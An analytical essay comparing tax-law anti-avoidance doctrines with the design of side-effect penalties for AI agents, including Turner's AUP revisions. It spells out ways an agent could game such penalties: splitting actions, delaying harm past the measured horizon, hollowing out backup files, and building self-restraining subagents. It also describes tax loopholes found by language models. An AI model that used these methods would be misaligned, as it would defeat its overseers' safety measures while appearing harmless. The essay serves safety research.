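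The end-result test depends on what people intended, which is hard to prove and makes planning uncertain. The Tax Court observed that the interdependence test has some of the same trouble, because a court often has to work out what the parties hoped to achieve before it can say whether a step was fruitless. The end-result test also misses people who really want the intermediate form. In *Linton v. United States* (2011), a couple put cash, securities and land into a company and gave interests in it to trusts for their children, claiming a 47% discount because the interests carried restrictions. A lower court joined the steps under all three tests, but the Ninth Circuit reversed its decision. *Estate and Succession Planning*, an account by the law firm Dean Mead, explains that the end-result test failed because the Lintons wanted the trusts to hold restricted interests without control of the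 assets, and had reported the gifts that way.

Time between the steps counts in the taxpayer's favour but is not decisive. The six months in the McDonald's case were not enough to keep the steps separate, but eleven days between funding a family partnership and giving away shares in it were enough in the 2008 case of Bianca Gross, as Johnson & Wales University summarizes it.

### Ramsay, Furniss and Craven

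British judges later developed a similar doctrine, then limited it. In *W. T. Ramsay Ltd v. Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1981), a farming company had made a taxable gain and bought a ready-made scheme to cancel it. The scheme created two assets at once, one designed to produce a tax-free gain and the other a matching deductible loss. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, looked at the scheme as a whole and found that the company had suffered no real loss.

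*Furniss v. Dawson* (1984) extended this to a plan with lasting effects. The Dawson family wanted to sell their companies to Wood Bastow. They first exchanged their shares for shares in Greenjacket, a new Isle of Man company, which sold the companies to Wood Bastow the same day. The exchange would have postponed the tax, but the Lords taxed the family as if they had sold directly, even though Greenjacket was a real company and kept the money. For this treatment to apply, Lord Brightman required that the steps form a preordained series and that at least one of them have no commercial purpose apart from avoiding tax.

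The House of Lords limited this approach in *Craven v. White* (1988). The owners of a family business also moved their shares to an Isle of Man company, but they were still negotiating and did not know whether a sale would go through, though one did within weeks. The Lords refused, by three votes to two, to join the steps, because a series is preordained only if, at the time of the first step, there is no practical likelihood that the rest will not follow. In the same judgment, they upheld Bowater's scheme because the buyer had broken off talks after Bowater divided the land among its sister companies, and came back only later.

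Taxpayers could then add uncertainty to a scheme on purpose. In a 2004 case about the insurer Scottish Provident, the parties had set an option's terms so that the scheme might not run to completion. The House of Lords ignored that risk because it had no commercial purpose.

A penalty can handle this kind of uncertainty better than the courts did if it applies to expected impact. If an agent makes the deletions depend on a random draw with a 90% chance of success, the penalty covers 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 units, so the agent can't avoid it by making the deletions slightly less than certain.

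### Joining an agent's actions

The American tests would each treat the eight batches differently. Under a binding-commitment rule, the designer would count the batches as one act if the agent had started a script it could no longer stop. The agent avoids this by deciding before each batch whether to continue.

Under an interdependence rule, the outcome depends on how the agent earns its reward. If it receives the 10 only when all the space is free, the first seven batches earn nothing without the eighth, so the rule treats all eight as one act. If it earns 1.25 per batch, each batch is worth deleting on its own, so the rule treats them separately. Missouri Southern State University's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner* describes a similar case, in which a buyer held a separate option on each of three parcels of land and did not have to take all three. The Tax Court therefore treated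 the sales as separate, which helped the taxpayers.

Applying an end-result rule requires knowing the agent's plan. Some agents search through explicit plans, which their designers can read more directly than a court can read a taxpayer's intentions. But many trained agents have only a policy that picks the next action, with no stored plan to inspect.

Joining steps can also work in the agent's favour, as it would have for the Gordons. If the designer treats deleting and restoring the backups as one act, the two largely cancel and the agent scores 9 again. The remedy is to add up the impacts without letting them cancel, and to apply the allowance *c* once to the total:

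$$\text{Penalty} = \beta \max\Big(\sum_t d_t - c,\ 0\Big)$$

With *c* and *β* both equal to 1, deleting in eight batches scores 10 − 7 = 3. Deleting and restoring scores 10 − (8 + 7 − 1) = −4. The careful route still scores 6. We can apply this formula without knowing what the agent intended, but we must know which actions fall within the sum.

Splitting a transfer by legal form is a related trick, used in the 2010 *Pierre* case. Suzanne Pierre put $4.25 million into a company and twelve days later transferred all of it to two family trusts, partly as gifts of 9.5% each and partly as sales. Small holdings can be valued at a larger discount because they carry less control. Bessemer Trust's *Pierre v. Commissioner* reports that she gave no reason other than tax for separating the gifts from the sales, and the court valued them together.

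### Why finer steps do not lower a summed penalty

AUP in its original form has no allowance per action, and Turner argued in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that splitting cannot help an agent there. Take an action made up of *n* smaller steps. Let *v*ₖ be how well the agent could pursue an auxiliary goal if it carried out the first *k* steps and then waited until the end of the plan. By the triangle inequality,

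$$|v_n - v_0| \ \le\ \sum_{k=1}^{n} |v_k - v_{k-1}|$$

The left side is the penalty for the action as a whole, and the right side is the total penalty when the designer penalizes every step. If each of the eight batches lowers the agent's ability by 1, both sides equal 8.

The argument assumes that the penalty is proportional to the change, so it fails for a penalty that includes an allowance or squares the change, as the examples above show. It also assumes that the auxiliary goals and the unit of impact stay the same as the steps get smaller. Turner's unit is the impact of one small reference action, such as making a single paperclip. This remains a single action however finely the designer divides the others. To stop the agent from inflating the unit, Turner uses the smallest non-zero value ever calculated and penalizes any action that the agent expects to raise it.

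Dividing an action into finer steps can make the penalty too high. Suppose the agent moves files between two disks. Its ability to achieve some goal falls from 10 to 4 while the files are in transit, and recovers to 9 when they arrive. The penalty is 1 if the move counts as a single action and 6 + 5 = 11 if it counts as two.

Some of Turner's readers thought that the penalty should not depend on how finely a designer divides the actions. One way to do this is to let the agent finish the whole plan and penalize only the overall difference. Turner objected that this is not dynamically consistent, meaning that the agent would judge the same plan differently once it was under way. At the outset, the penalty for the file transfer is 1. Halfway through, if the comparison restarts from the current state, the penalty is 5 for finishing and 0 for stopping, so the agent may abandon the files in transit.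 Turner did not settle how to permit plans that have little impact overall but begin with a drastic step, while keeping the agent safe to switch off at any moment.

### Delaying the effect

An agent can also take a single step and arrange for its effect to appear after the measuring period. Turner called this impact shunting. The original AUP divides time into long periods called epochs, and the agent plans only to the end of the current one. As the end approaches, the penalty covers less and less of what happens later, so the agent has a reason to save its most harmful actions for the end of the epoch.

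No-op forecasts, or inaction rollouts, are the usual defence. Their reach depends on how the designer compares them. Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at one later time step, which, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, misses anything that happens after it. Their own version includes every later step but gives the distant ones less weight. If *V*(*s*ₖ) is the value of the state after *k* no-ops, the value of the whole forecast is

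$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V(s_k)$$

Lasting damage that begins after *K* steps therefore counts for only *γ*ᴷ of its full size. Suppose the agent frees the space now by moving the backups to a scratch disk that the server wipes automatically. It receives its reward of 10 immediately and a penalty of 8*γ*ᴷ. At a discount factor of 0.99 and a weight of 1, this beats the careful route's original score of 5 if the wipe is at least 47 steps away. At 0.999, the wipe must be at least 470 steps away. A higher discount factor thus means the agent must delay the damage longer to come out ahead, but the designer must then trust forecasts that reach much further ahead.

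The forecasts are also unreliable whenever the agent has to keep acting to finish safely. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. The forecast assumes it does nothing after take-off, so the penalty reflects a fall even if the agent would have landed well. The penalty can also be too small. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving on a winding road would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the car crashes in the no-op forecast anyway. The agent in one of Turner's gridworlds adapted to the forecast. It had to cross a dog's path without running over the dog, and it put off crossing until near the end of its plan, when the forecast no longer left it standing in the way for long.

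Lindner and colleagues suggest forecasting with the agent's current policy instead of no-ops. The forecast would then include the landing and, as soon as the agent deleted the first batch of backups, the deletion of all the remaining batches, much as the end-result test does. But the designer has to avoid counting the same batches repeatedly. If the designer compares each deletion with doing nothing from then on, the penalty is 8 for the first batch, 7 for the second and so on, or 36 in total. Honest work done in many small steps would be overpenalized in the same way. If the designer instead uses the agent's policy in both forecasts, the penalty almost disappears, because an agent that skips a batch now deletes it a step later, so both forecasts end with the backups gone.

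### Where one plan ends and the next begins

All these methods need a boundary between one plan and the next. The agent should not choose it, because it could declare each batch a separate plan. Replanning can have the same effect without any such declaration. Turner noticed that an agent that replans at every step could press a harmful button indefinitely. If each press fails to bring the expected reward, the agent plans again, and the penalties for earlier presses no longer count. Turner's correction carries past penalties forward into any plan that involves doing something, until the epoch ends.

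The designer could set the boundary by the calendar, as tax law does with annual returns. An agent allowed 1 unit of impact per day would then delete one batch a day. Taxpayers who wait usually run a risk, like the restaurant owners whose shares lost $8 in two weeks. In *Linton*, the lower court found no evidence of real economic risk during the alleged gap and counted that against the couple. A software agent runs no comparable risk by waiting and loses only what the discount factor takes off a later reward. A delay that signals a genuine change of plan by a taxpayer is therefore weak evidence of one by an agent.

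If the impact total resets at the end of each assigned task, the agent gains nothing by waiting, but whoever assigns the tasks determines how often the total resets. A user who asks for a little more space on eight occasions gives the agent eight allowances. A total that never resets would prevent this, but an agent that did many useful jobs with a small impact each would use up its allowance.

The American gift tax combines the two approaches. Each year a donor can give each recipient up to a set amount, and anything above it counts toward the donor's lifetime total. A designer could likewise keep a running total for each thing or person affected. All deletions from one team's backups would then add up, however long the agent waited between them, while temporary files it cleared for other teams would count toward separate totals. The designer would have to decide in advance which totals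 to keep, and an agent could still spread its damage across many of them.

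## Gaps between measured impact and real impact

Adding up the impact of every step helps only if the penalty measures the right thing. Suppose the designer of the agent on the company server measures impact by counting how many of other people's files have disappeared. The agent can then free the disk space by emptying each backup file without deleting it. The other team loses its data, but the measured impact is 0 because every file name remains. The agent scores 10 at any penalty weight, while the careful route still scores 5 at a weight of 1.

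Comparing file sizes instead would not catch an agent that replaces each backup with a sparse file of the same length, because neither the number of files nor their reported sizes would change. Many file systems support sparse files, which report their full length but use almost no disk space for their empty stretches. Comparing the contents byte by byte would catch the replacement, but it would also penalize the agent for compressing a file, which changes nearly every byte without losing any data. None of these measures checks whether the other team can still restore its data, which is what the designer cares about.

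### Substance over form

Under the doctrine of substance over form, American courts tax a transaction by what it does rather than by its legal form. A standard example is the Supreme Court's *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Court Holding Co* (1945). Minnie Miller and her husband owned a company whose only property was an apartment building. The company negotiated a sale, accepted $1,000 from the buyers and reached an oral agreement. On February 22, 1940, when the parties met to put the agreement in writing, the company's lawyer said the sale could not go ahead because the company would owe a large tax.

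A company owed no tax for handing property to its shareholders. The next day the company transferred the building to the Millers as a liquidating dividend, and they contracted to sell it on nearly the same terms, counting the $1,000 toward the price. The Court upheld the finding that the company had made the sale, viewing the Millers as only "a conduit through which to pass title".

Five years later, a similar sequence of events had the opposite tax result. Cane, in *United States v. Cumberland Public Service Co*, describes a Kentucky power company that could not compete with a local cooperative. The cooperative did not want the company's shares but offered to buy its equipment. The company refused because of the tax, so its shareholders offered to take the equipment out of the company and sell it themselves. In *United States v. Cumberland Pub. Svc. Co* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted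 the trial court's finding that the shareholders had made the sale. It added that a company may liquidate even if a primary motive is to avoid corporate tax.

In both cases the buyer ended up with the property and the shareholders with the money. The cases differed mainly in who negotiated the sale, which is arguably also a matter of form. A designer who wants a penalty to depend on substance would have to decide whether this difference should count.

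The U.S. Supreme Court's *Frank Lyon Co. v. United States* (1978) shows how hard it can be to identify a transaction's substance. Worthen, an Arkansas bank, wanted a new headquarters, but banking rules kept it from financing and owning the building in the usual way. It sold the building to Frank Lyon Company, a home furnishings distributor, as construction went on, and leased it back. Lyon put in $500,000 and borrowed $7,140,000 from an insurer. Worthen's rent over the first 25 years equalled Lyon's loan payments. On several dates, Worthen could buy the building back by covering the remaining loan and paying Lyon its $500,000 with 6% interest.

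Lyon deducted depreciation on the building, as owners are allowed to. The tax authority argued that Worthen was the real owner and that Lyon had merely lent it $500,000. The Court sided with Lyon, remarking that there was "no simple device available to peel away the form of this transaction". It listed more than twenty relevant circumstances, including that Lyon alone owed the money to the insurer and that regulators had insisted on an independent owner. The Court also noted that the government would lose little revenue, because Worthen could have claimed the same depreciation if it had kept the building.

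Justice Stevens dissented and proposed a simpler test. He asked who would gain or lose if the building's value changed. If Worthen bought the building back, Lyon would receive its $500,000 plus interest whether the value had doubled or halved, so Stevens regarded Worthen as the owner until it gave up its option to buy.

Stevens's approach is easier to turn into a penalty than the majority's list is. On the server, the designer could periodically run a test restore of the other team's data. Emptied and sparse files would fail, and losslessly compressed files would pass. But the designer can write this test only because they know what backups are for.

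### The benchmark of real income

A court that looks past the form of a transaction needs some idea of real income to compare it with. Many tax scholars use the Haig-Simons definition, named after the economists Robert Haig and Henry Simons:

$$\text{Income} = \text{consumption} + \text{change in wealth}$$

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) describes a scheme that fails this test. A foreigner owns an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20. The parties pass it through a trust so that an American taxpayer can report the $80 loss. The American is no poorer, so the loss is zero under the Haig-Simons definition, even if the paperwork fits the statute.

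Luke, in *What Would Henry Simons Do?* (2011), proposes using the Haig-Simons definition of income when a court cannot tell what Congress intended. Courts applying the related doctrine of economic substance often disregard a suspect transaction. Luke would require a business or investment purpose and tax what the transaction actually accomplished, so a taxpayer could deduct a loss only to the extent it was real. Luke suggests, based on five well-known cases, that the government may do better in court when the Haig-Simons answer is easy to work out.

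The definition does not specify who the taxpayer is or what the tax rate should be, and Luke observes that avoidance schemes often exploit these gaps. It would not have helped much in *Court Holding* or *Cumberland*, where the dispute was over whose gain it was. Similarly, a perfect measure of impact would not settle whether an agent should be held responsible for its subagents.

Formal rules also have advantages, which David Weisbach, a law professor at the University of Chicago, weighed against their weaknesses in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). People can easily apply a clear rule to thousands of ordinary transactions. A broad standard is easier to draft but requires more judgment in each case. Simple rules get some unusual transactions wrong, however, and these transactions become more common because tax advisers look for them and sell them to clients. If the legislature answers each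 scheme with another rule, the law becomes complicated and the new rules have gaps of their own. Weisbach therefore favoured combining simple rules with a broad standard against abuse.

His argument applies with more force to a trained agent. Counting files might work well enough for a careless colleague, since few people would accidentally empty files and leave their names in place. But training searches for whatever earns the most reward. If one plan in a million avoids the penalty and the search finds it, that plan becomes the agent's normal behaviour.

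### Whether impact can ignore human values

Real impact has no agreed definition comparable to Haig-Simons income. Defining it as harm to whatever people value would require a full specification of those values, and a designer who had one would have little need for a side-effect penalty. Researchers have therefore looked for a measure that makes little or no reference to human values.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thinks it is hard for a penalty to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work. One of his examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. If people had valued human superiority at games very highly, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A penalty independent of human values would be the same for AlphaGo in that world as in ours, so it could not forbid the program there and permit it here. Shah did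 not claim to have proved that the three aims are incompatible.

Krakovna agreed with him in her interview with AXRP. She thought a measure both useful and neutral about values was probably impossible. The host, Daniel Filan, had pointed out that almost anything a person does changes the weather slightly, and that deliberately steering a hurricane into a major city also changes the weather. He asked what distinguishes the two except that people care about one of them.

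Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment, even ordinary movement eventually produces a state very different from the baseline. A heavy penalty then stops the agent from doing anything, while a light one may fail to distinguish a hurricane from a harmless change in the wind. The problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting the detailed effects of their actions. Describing the world more coarsely helps somewhat, but differences in weather still show up, and an advanced agent may need finer detail to predict its effects. They also note that some side effects are neutral or even good.

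Krakovna worried that a neutral measure would mostly register things like heat and the positions of air molecules. She also raised the problem that every action is likely to have large effects that are hard to foresee. Taking a different route to work, for example, may change which people are born. People get around this by holding one another responsible only for effects they can easily predict. But if a penalty did the same, an agent might deliberately cause harm in ways that were hard to predict. She does not think neutrality is important in itself. A measure would be worth having if it were easier to build than a full account of human values, and a designer might learn much of what the measure needs from how people have already arranged the world.

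Turner was more optimistic about neutrality. He argued that AUP measures what an agent can achieve, not how far the world has changed. Money, computing power and freedom from shutdown are useful for nearly any goal, so an agent that seizes them will become better at most auxiliary goals, including arbitrary ones unrelated to people. He also thought it should be possible to build an AI that does only small things without completely specifying human values.

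Shah's example is a persuasive argument against any measure meant to be safe regardless of what people value. Turner's argument can still hold if most catastrophes require an agent to gain a great deal of power, but it doesn't cover the missing backups, which matter because a particular team needs them. Krakovna's position seems the most practical for harms of this size. The trial restoration requires knowing some of what people value, but far from all of it.

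### Optimizing an incomplete measure

A short list of protected things leaves others out, and the agent may sacrifice those. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such omissions must become harmful under certain conditions. In their model, people care about *L* attributes of the world and want more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The designer gives the agent a proxy goal that rewards more of some attributes and omits at least one.

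One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its users and owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The real value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Real value |
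|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Even balance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the real value rise together, so early results would look encouraging. But after the point where benefits and harms balance, each further gain in the proxy does more harm than good, and the system ends up in a worse state than it began.

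The loss in this example is modest because the neglected attributes stop at zero. The main theorem covers cases in which they can fall much further. Let *U*(*s*) be the real value of state *s*, and let *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 mean that the state is possible given the available resources. The first condition is that, for every level of value *u*, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact. Roughly, this means that if the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result becomes either impossible or worse than *u*. The second condition is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. If both hold, an agent that fully optimizes the proxy will eventually bring the real value down to *u* or below, however low *u* is. How far the omitted attribute must be able to fall depends on *u*. The result holds for every incomplete proxy of this kind and every method of optimization.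 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that the guarantee of harm requires the first condition.

The theorem assumes that the agent pursues one fixed proxy to the end. If the designer had stopped the system at the even balance, people would have gained 4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore recommend that designers keep revising an agent's goal while the agent works.

Their other remedy is an ideal version of a side-effect penalty. If the agent holds every omitted attribute constant and the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the table, this would mean fixing diversity and well-being at 7. The squares of those two values use up 98 of the 100, so revenue and engagement could not both rise above 1, and the system could do no better than stay at 16. Full protection would prevent both the fall to 14.1 and the rise to 20. Shah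 was concerned about this conflict between safety and usefulness.

A real penalty has to approximate this protection without a complete list of what to protect, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult. The theorem assumes a proxy that rewards more of each listed attribute, so it does not apply directly to a penalty that holds some attributes in place. But the same thing can still happen, as when the designer protects only the number of files on the server and the agent frees space at the expense of the files' contents.

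### Turner's revisions of AUP

In 2020 Turner tried to close the gaps in AUP one by one, with a highly intelligent agent in mind. He began with a single auxiliary goal, survival, which gives the agent a reward of 1 while it is switched on and 0 otherwise. Gathering resources, avoiding shutdown and taking over the world would all improve the agent's prospects of survival, so he considered this a fairly good stand-in for power. Before multiplying by the weight *λ*, the penalty is

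$$\frac{\big|Q_{\text{aux}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{aux}}(s,\varnothing)\big|}{Q_{\text{aux}}(s,\varnothing)}$$

An agent can escape this penalty with a version of Armstrong's subagent that keeps the agent's measured ability to survive constant while the agent's power over everything else grows.

Turner's first change was to replace the auxiliary goal with the agent's own task reward *r*:

$$\frac{\big|Q_r(s,a) - Q_r(s,\varnothing)\big|}{Q_r(s,\varnothing)}$$

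The agent seeks power to earn more reward, and this formula measures how much it could earn. A subagent that kept the measurement low would also keep the agent from earning more. But *Q*ᵣ includes an action's immediate reward, so the formula penalizes the agent for doing its task.

The second change removed the immediate reward. Let *V*ᵣ(*s*) be the most task reward that the agent could collect from state *s* onward, and let *s*ₐ and *s*∅ be the states that follow the action and the no-op. In a world without randomness, the penalty becomes

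$$\frac{\big|V_r(s_a) - V_r(s_\varnothing)\big|}{Q_r(s,\varnothing)}$$

AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that the agent can now take any amount of reward in a single step without a penalty. The formula is therefore safe only if an agent that maximizes immediate reward is safe.

The denominator caused another problem. As an agent becomes more powerful, it could earn more even after a no-op, so the denominator grows and the penalty shrinks. Turner was especially concerned about the last small gains. He guessed that an agent could get from 50% to 90% of the maximum reward by being more useful and taking basic precautions, whereas getting from 90% to 99% would probably involve taking power from people. His third change was to divide by what the agent loses if it does nothing for one step:

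$$\frac{\big|V_r(s_a) - V_r(s_\varnothing)\big|}{V_r(s) - Q_r(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the agent could earn 10 from its present state, the discount factor is 0.99, and a no-op leaves the world as it was. Waiting one step lowers the 10 to 9.9. The best action brings no immediate reward but leads to a state worth 10.1, so the agent's ability changes by 0.1. Dividing by the old denominator of 9.9 would give a penalty of about 0.01*λ*. The new denominator is also about 0.1, so the penalty is about *λ*. The agent now receives as large a penalty for small steps toward greater power as for large ones.

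This version still penalized the agent for losing ability, which it may have to do if it chooses a gentler plan than the one that earns the most. The fourth change therefore counted only gains:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(V_r(s_a) - V_r(s_\varnothing),\ 0\big)}{V_r(s) - Q_r(s,\varnothing)}$$

Turner tested this formula in a gridworld where the agent can disable its own off-switch and then finish a level for a reward of 1. With a simple learning version of the original formula, the agent disabled the switch at any penalty weight *λ* up to 1. Its main penalty, about *λ*, came from finishing the level, which left it unable to pursue any auxiliary goal. With the final formula, the agent disabled the switch only at weights up to 0.125. This formula penalised the steps leading to the finish but not the finish itself. The weights multiply different quantities, so the new penalty is not necessarily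 eight times as strong. Turner treated the test as a basic check and left open whether the formula would produce mild behaviour in richer environments.

### What the final formula misses

One way around the penalty survived all four changes. A reader called Ofer found it, and Armstrong worked it out in correspondence with Turner. The agent spends *N* turns building a subagent that will pursue the task reward, and programs it to behave as follows:

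1. If the agent finishes on time, after *N* turns, the subagent restrains the agent for one turn and then pursues the reward.
2. If the agent finishes one turn late, the subagent pursues the reward immediately.

Suppose building takes five turns and the subagent then needs three to earn the reward. If the agent works without a break, the reward arrives after 5 + 1 + 3 = 9 turns. If it pauses for one turn, the reward arrives after 6 + 3 = 9 turns. Working and pausing are equally good for the agent, so *V*ᵣ is the same after both and the penalty for building is zero. Once the subagent exists, the agent chooses the no-op forever and still incurs no penalty. Turner saw the problem's persistence as some, though not strong, evidence that it was harder than the ones he had fixed.

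Krakovna's more basic objection was that the revised formula cannot prevent side effects even in principle, because it measures only the agent's ability to earn its own reward. In her example, an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory accidentally lets one escape, causing a pandemic. The AI receives no penalty for the pandemic, which does not help it design more viruses, but it is penalized for reading a biology textbook because that does help.

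The server example gives the same result. If the agent does nothing, it can still delete the backups later, whereas deleting them now uses up that opportunity, so its ability to earn further reward does not rise. The final formula therefore gives a penalty of zero, and the agent scores 10, as it did when the designer counted files.

Turner accepted that the formula was unsuitable for ordinary side effects. He wanted to stop a superintelligent agent from seizing power, and thought an agent that people still had power over would avoid breaking vases because it would get into trouble. Krakovna replied that an AI could cause a pandemic or a nuclear war without taking over anything. These examples seem to rule out using the formula alone, but a designer could combine it with a separate penalty for lost options.

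Shah questioned whether the underlying idea was clear enough to formalize. Turner had compared it to telling a factory manager to make many paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make the staff work longer hours or find better steel. Answering these questions again requires a benchmark, here for the factory's normal capacity. Krakovna also expected that, depending on the weight, the formula would either stop the agent from acting or let it pursue its reward freely. She proposed testing whether an agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, or whether it would only switch between takeover and doing nothing.

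### Using language models to find gaps

Designers can use language models to help find gaps. Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested whether two models could find gaps in American tax law, using 36 known avoidance strategies. Each strategy took a tax expert at least nine hours to reconstruct and check. They gave each model the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a complete strategy. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully workable one in 11 of the 36 cases, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 did so in 7. Both models date from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

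One of o1-preview's strategies appeared to be new. It avoids the straddle rule, which postpones a loss while the investor still has an unreported gain on the opposite position. Several investors share a trust fund that holds both halves of a straddle. If a taxpayer owns 90% of the fund when it closes the losing half at a $100 loss, the taxpayer reports $90 of that loss. The other investors then add enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10%. In a later accounting period of the same year, the fund closes the winning half at a $100 gain, and the taxpayer reports only $10 of it. The fund has broken even, but the taxpayer has a net loss of $80 to deduct. The straddle rule does not postpone the loss because both halves close in the same tax year.

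The models were less reliable at recognizing strategies that fail. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy no longer worked, then asked the models whether it was at least legally arguable. An expert would have rejected all 36, but OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted 20. When the models graded complete strategies written by other models, their grades also agreed poorly with an expert's.

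A designer's task is easier in one respect, because a penalty is already a formula and a computer can score any plan in a simulation. Blair-Stanek and colleagues describe a similar method for tax law by Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025), who translated legal rules into code and let simulated agents explore them. An unusually profitable series of actions signalled a possible loophole, but did not prove abuse, and translating the law was expensive. On the server, such a search could flag every plan that frees a lot of space with almost no penalty. That would include both emptying the backups and compressing them without loss, so someone would still have to check which plan left the other team with its data.

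## Testing whether an action serves the task or the penalty

Compressing the backups and emptying them both free a lot of space for almost no penalty. A designer who cannot measure the difference could instead ask why the agent acted. Tax law has many such rules, called purpose tests, which treat an act differently depending on the reason for it. A purpose test can catch evasion that the penalty misses. For example, few agents would have a reason to build a subagent that dismantles itself on cue, except to lower a penalty.

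### Business purpose and economic substance

American courts drew two requirements from *Gregory v. Helvering*. A transaction has a business purpose if the taxpayer had a reason for it other than saving tax. It has economic substance if it changed the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax saved. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* explains that such doctrines let courts deny a tax benefit even when the transaction satisfies the literal terms of the statute. Before 2010, courts disagreed about whether a transaction had to meet both requirements or only one.

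Congress settled this in 2010 with section 7701(o) of the Internal Revenue Code. In any case where the economic substance doctrine is "relevant", a transaction must now pass both parts of a test:

1. The transaction changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from federal income tax effects.
2. The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it, apart from federal income tax effects.

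A taxpayer can therefore fail the test for lack of a non-tax purpose despite risking real money, or because the transaction changed nothing, even if the purpose was sincere. *Economic Substance Doctrine* (Wells, 2010) traces the statute partly to a 2004 decision in which a trial court questioned whether judges could ever override a taxpayer's compliance with the tax code.

The same Act added a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction. The IRS's *Notice 2010-62* (2010) applies these rules to transactions from March 31, 2010 onward. The law firm Miller & Chevalier describes the penalty as strict liability, meaning a taxpayer cannot escape it by showing good faith.

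A surcharge matters when the authority catches only some schemes. Suppose the designer of the agent on the server detects delegation with probability *p*, then charges the subagent's 8 units plus a surcharge *s*. At a weight of 1, delegation scores on average

$$9 - 8p(1+s)$$

The careful route scores 5, so without a surcharge the designer has to catch more than half of all delegations to deter them. A 20% surcharge lowers that threshold to about 42%, and a 40% surcharge lowers it to about 36%.

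### Liberty Global v. United States

In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), the Tenth Circuit considered how broadly the statute applies. Liberty Global, an American telecommunications company, owned most of a Belgian holding company through a foreign subsidiary. Selling this stake would produce a gain of $2.4 billion. A 2017 law taxes American owners on most earnings of the foreign companies they control and lets them deduct certain dividends from those companies. But the tax on earnings applies only to an owner that still holds the shares on the last day of the tax year.

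Liberty Global used this gap in a four-step plan called Project Soy, carried out over four days in December 2018. The first three steps rearranged debts and securities within the Belgian group to create $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. In the fourth, an affiliate sold the stake to Liberty Global's own British parent before the year ended. The law treats the gain on such a sale as a dividend, up to the amount of the company's earnings. Liberty Global therefore deducted the whole gain, claimed it owed no tax on the artificial earnings, and sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

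The company admitted that the first three steps failed both parts of the test. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant, because the plan complied with the code and used ordinary operations such as forming a company. On April 21, 2026, the court ruled against the company, two to one. The majority held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to obtain a benefit that Congress did not intend. The majority looked at the plan as a whole, because otherwise advisers could protect any scheme by adding a few ordinary steps.

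Judge Eid, who dissented, thought this reading gave the word "relevant" no effect. She would apply the doctrine only where the statute's own terms depend on economic reality, as "loss" and "indebtedness" do. Congress sometimes wants people to act for tax reasons alone, for example when it offers credits for clean energy, and a purpose test that covered everything would defeat those incentives.

On August 17, 2026, the Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case, though three of the twelve participating judges voted to rehear it. The ruling stands unless the Supreme Court reverses it. The ruling is narrow despite the sums involved, because the company's admissions left only relevance in dispute. Courts remain divided on relevance. In *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), the Tax Court held that relevance is a separate question from the two-part test.

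### Inferring purpose from outward facts

Few taxpayers admit that they had no purpose besides tax, so courts usually infer it from what they did. The trial court in Liberty Global found that the evidence supported the company's admissions. The company's documents described the plan as exploiting a "mismatch". The plan went through sixteen versions, and while revising it, the company watched for new regulations that might close the gap. The company also conceded that it would probably not have taken the first three steps without the fourth.

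A designer can look for similar signs in an agent's logs. Suppose the agent drafts sixteen plans that free the same amount of space, and each differs from the last only in having a lower penalty. The drafts are good evidence that the agent was trying to lower the penalty, although an agent that learned during training how to do this would leave no drafts.

### Sole, main and principal purposes

Most transactions have more than one purpose, so a purpose test has to say how much tax motivation is too much. A sole-purpose test denies a benefit only if the taxpayer had no other reason. A main-purpose test denies it if tax was the leading reason. A test of "one of the main purposes" denies it if tax was an important reason, even when another mattered more. Suppose, as a simplification, that the gains a taxpayer expects reveal the strength of each purpose:

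| Expected business gain | Expected tax saving | Sole purpose | Main purpose | One of the main purposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Denied | Denied | Denied |
| 20 | 80 | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| 60 | 40 | Allowed | Allowed | Probably denied |

A taxpayer can get past a sole-purpose test by adding a small real business to a scheme. Section 7701(o) makes this harder by requiring the non-tax purpose to be substantial.

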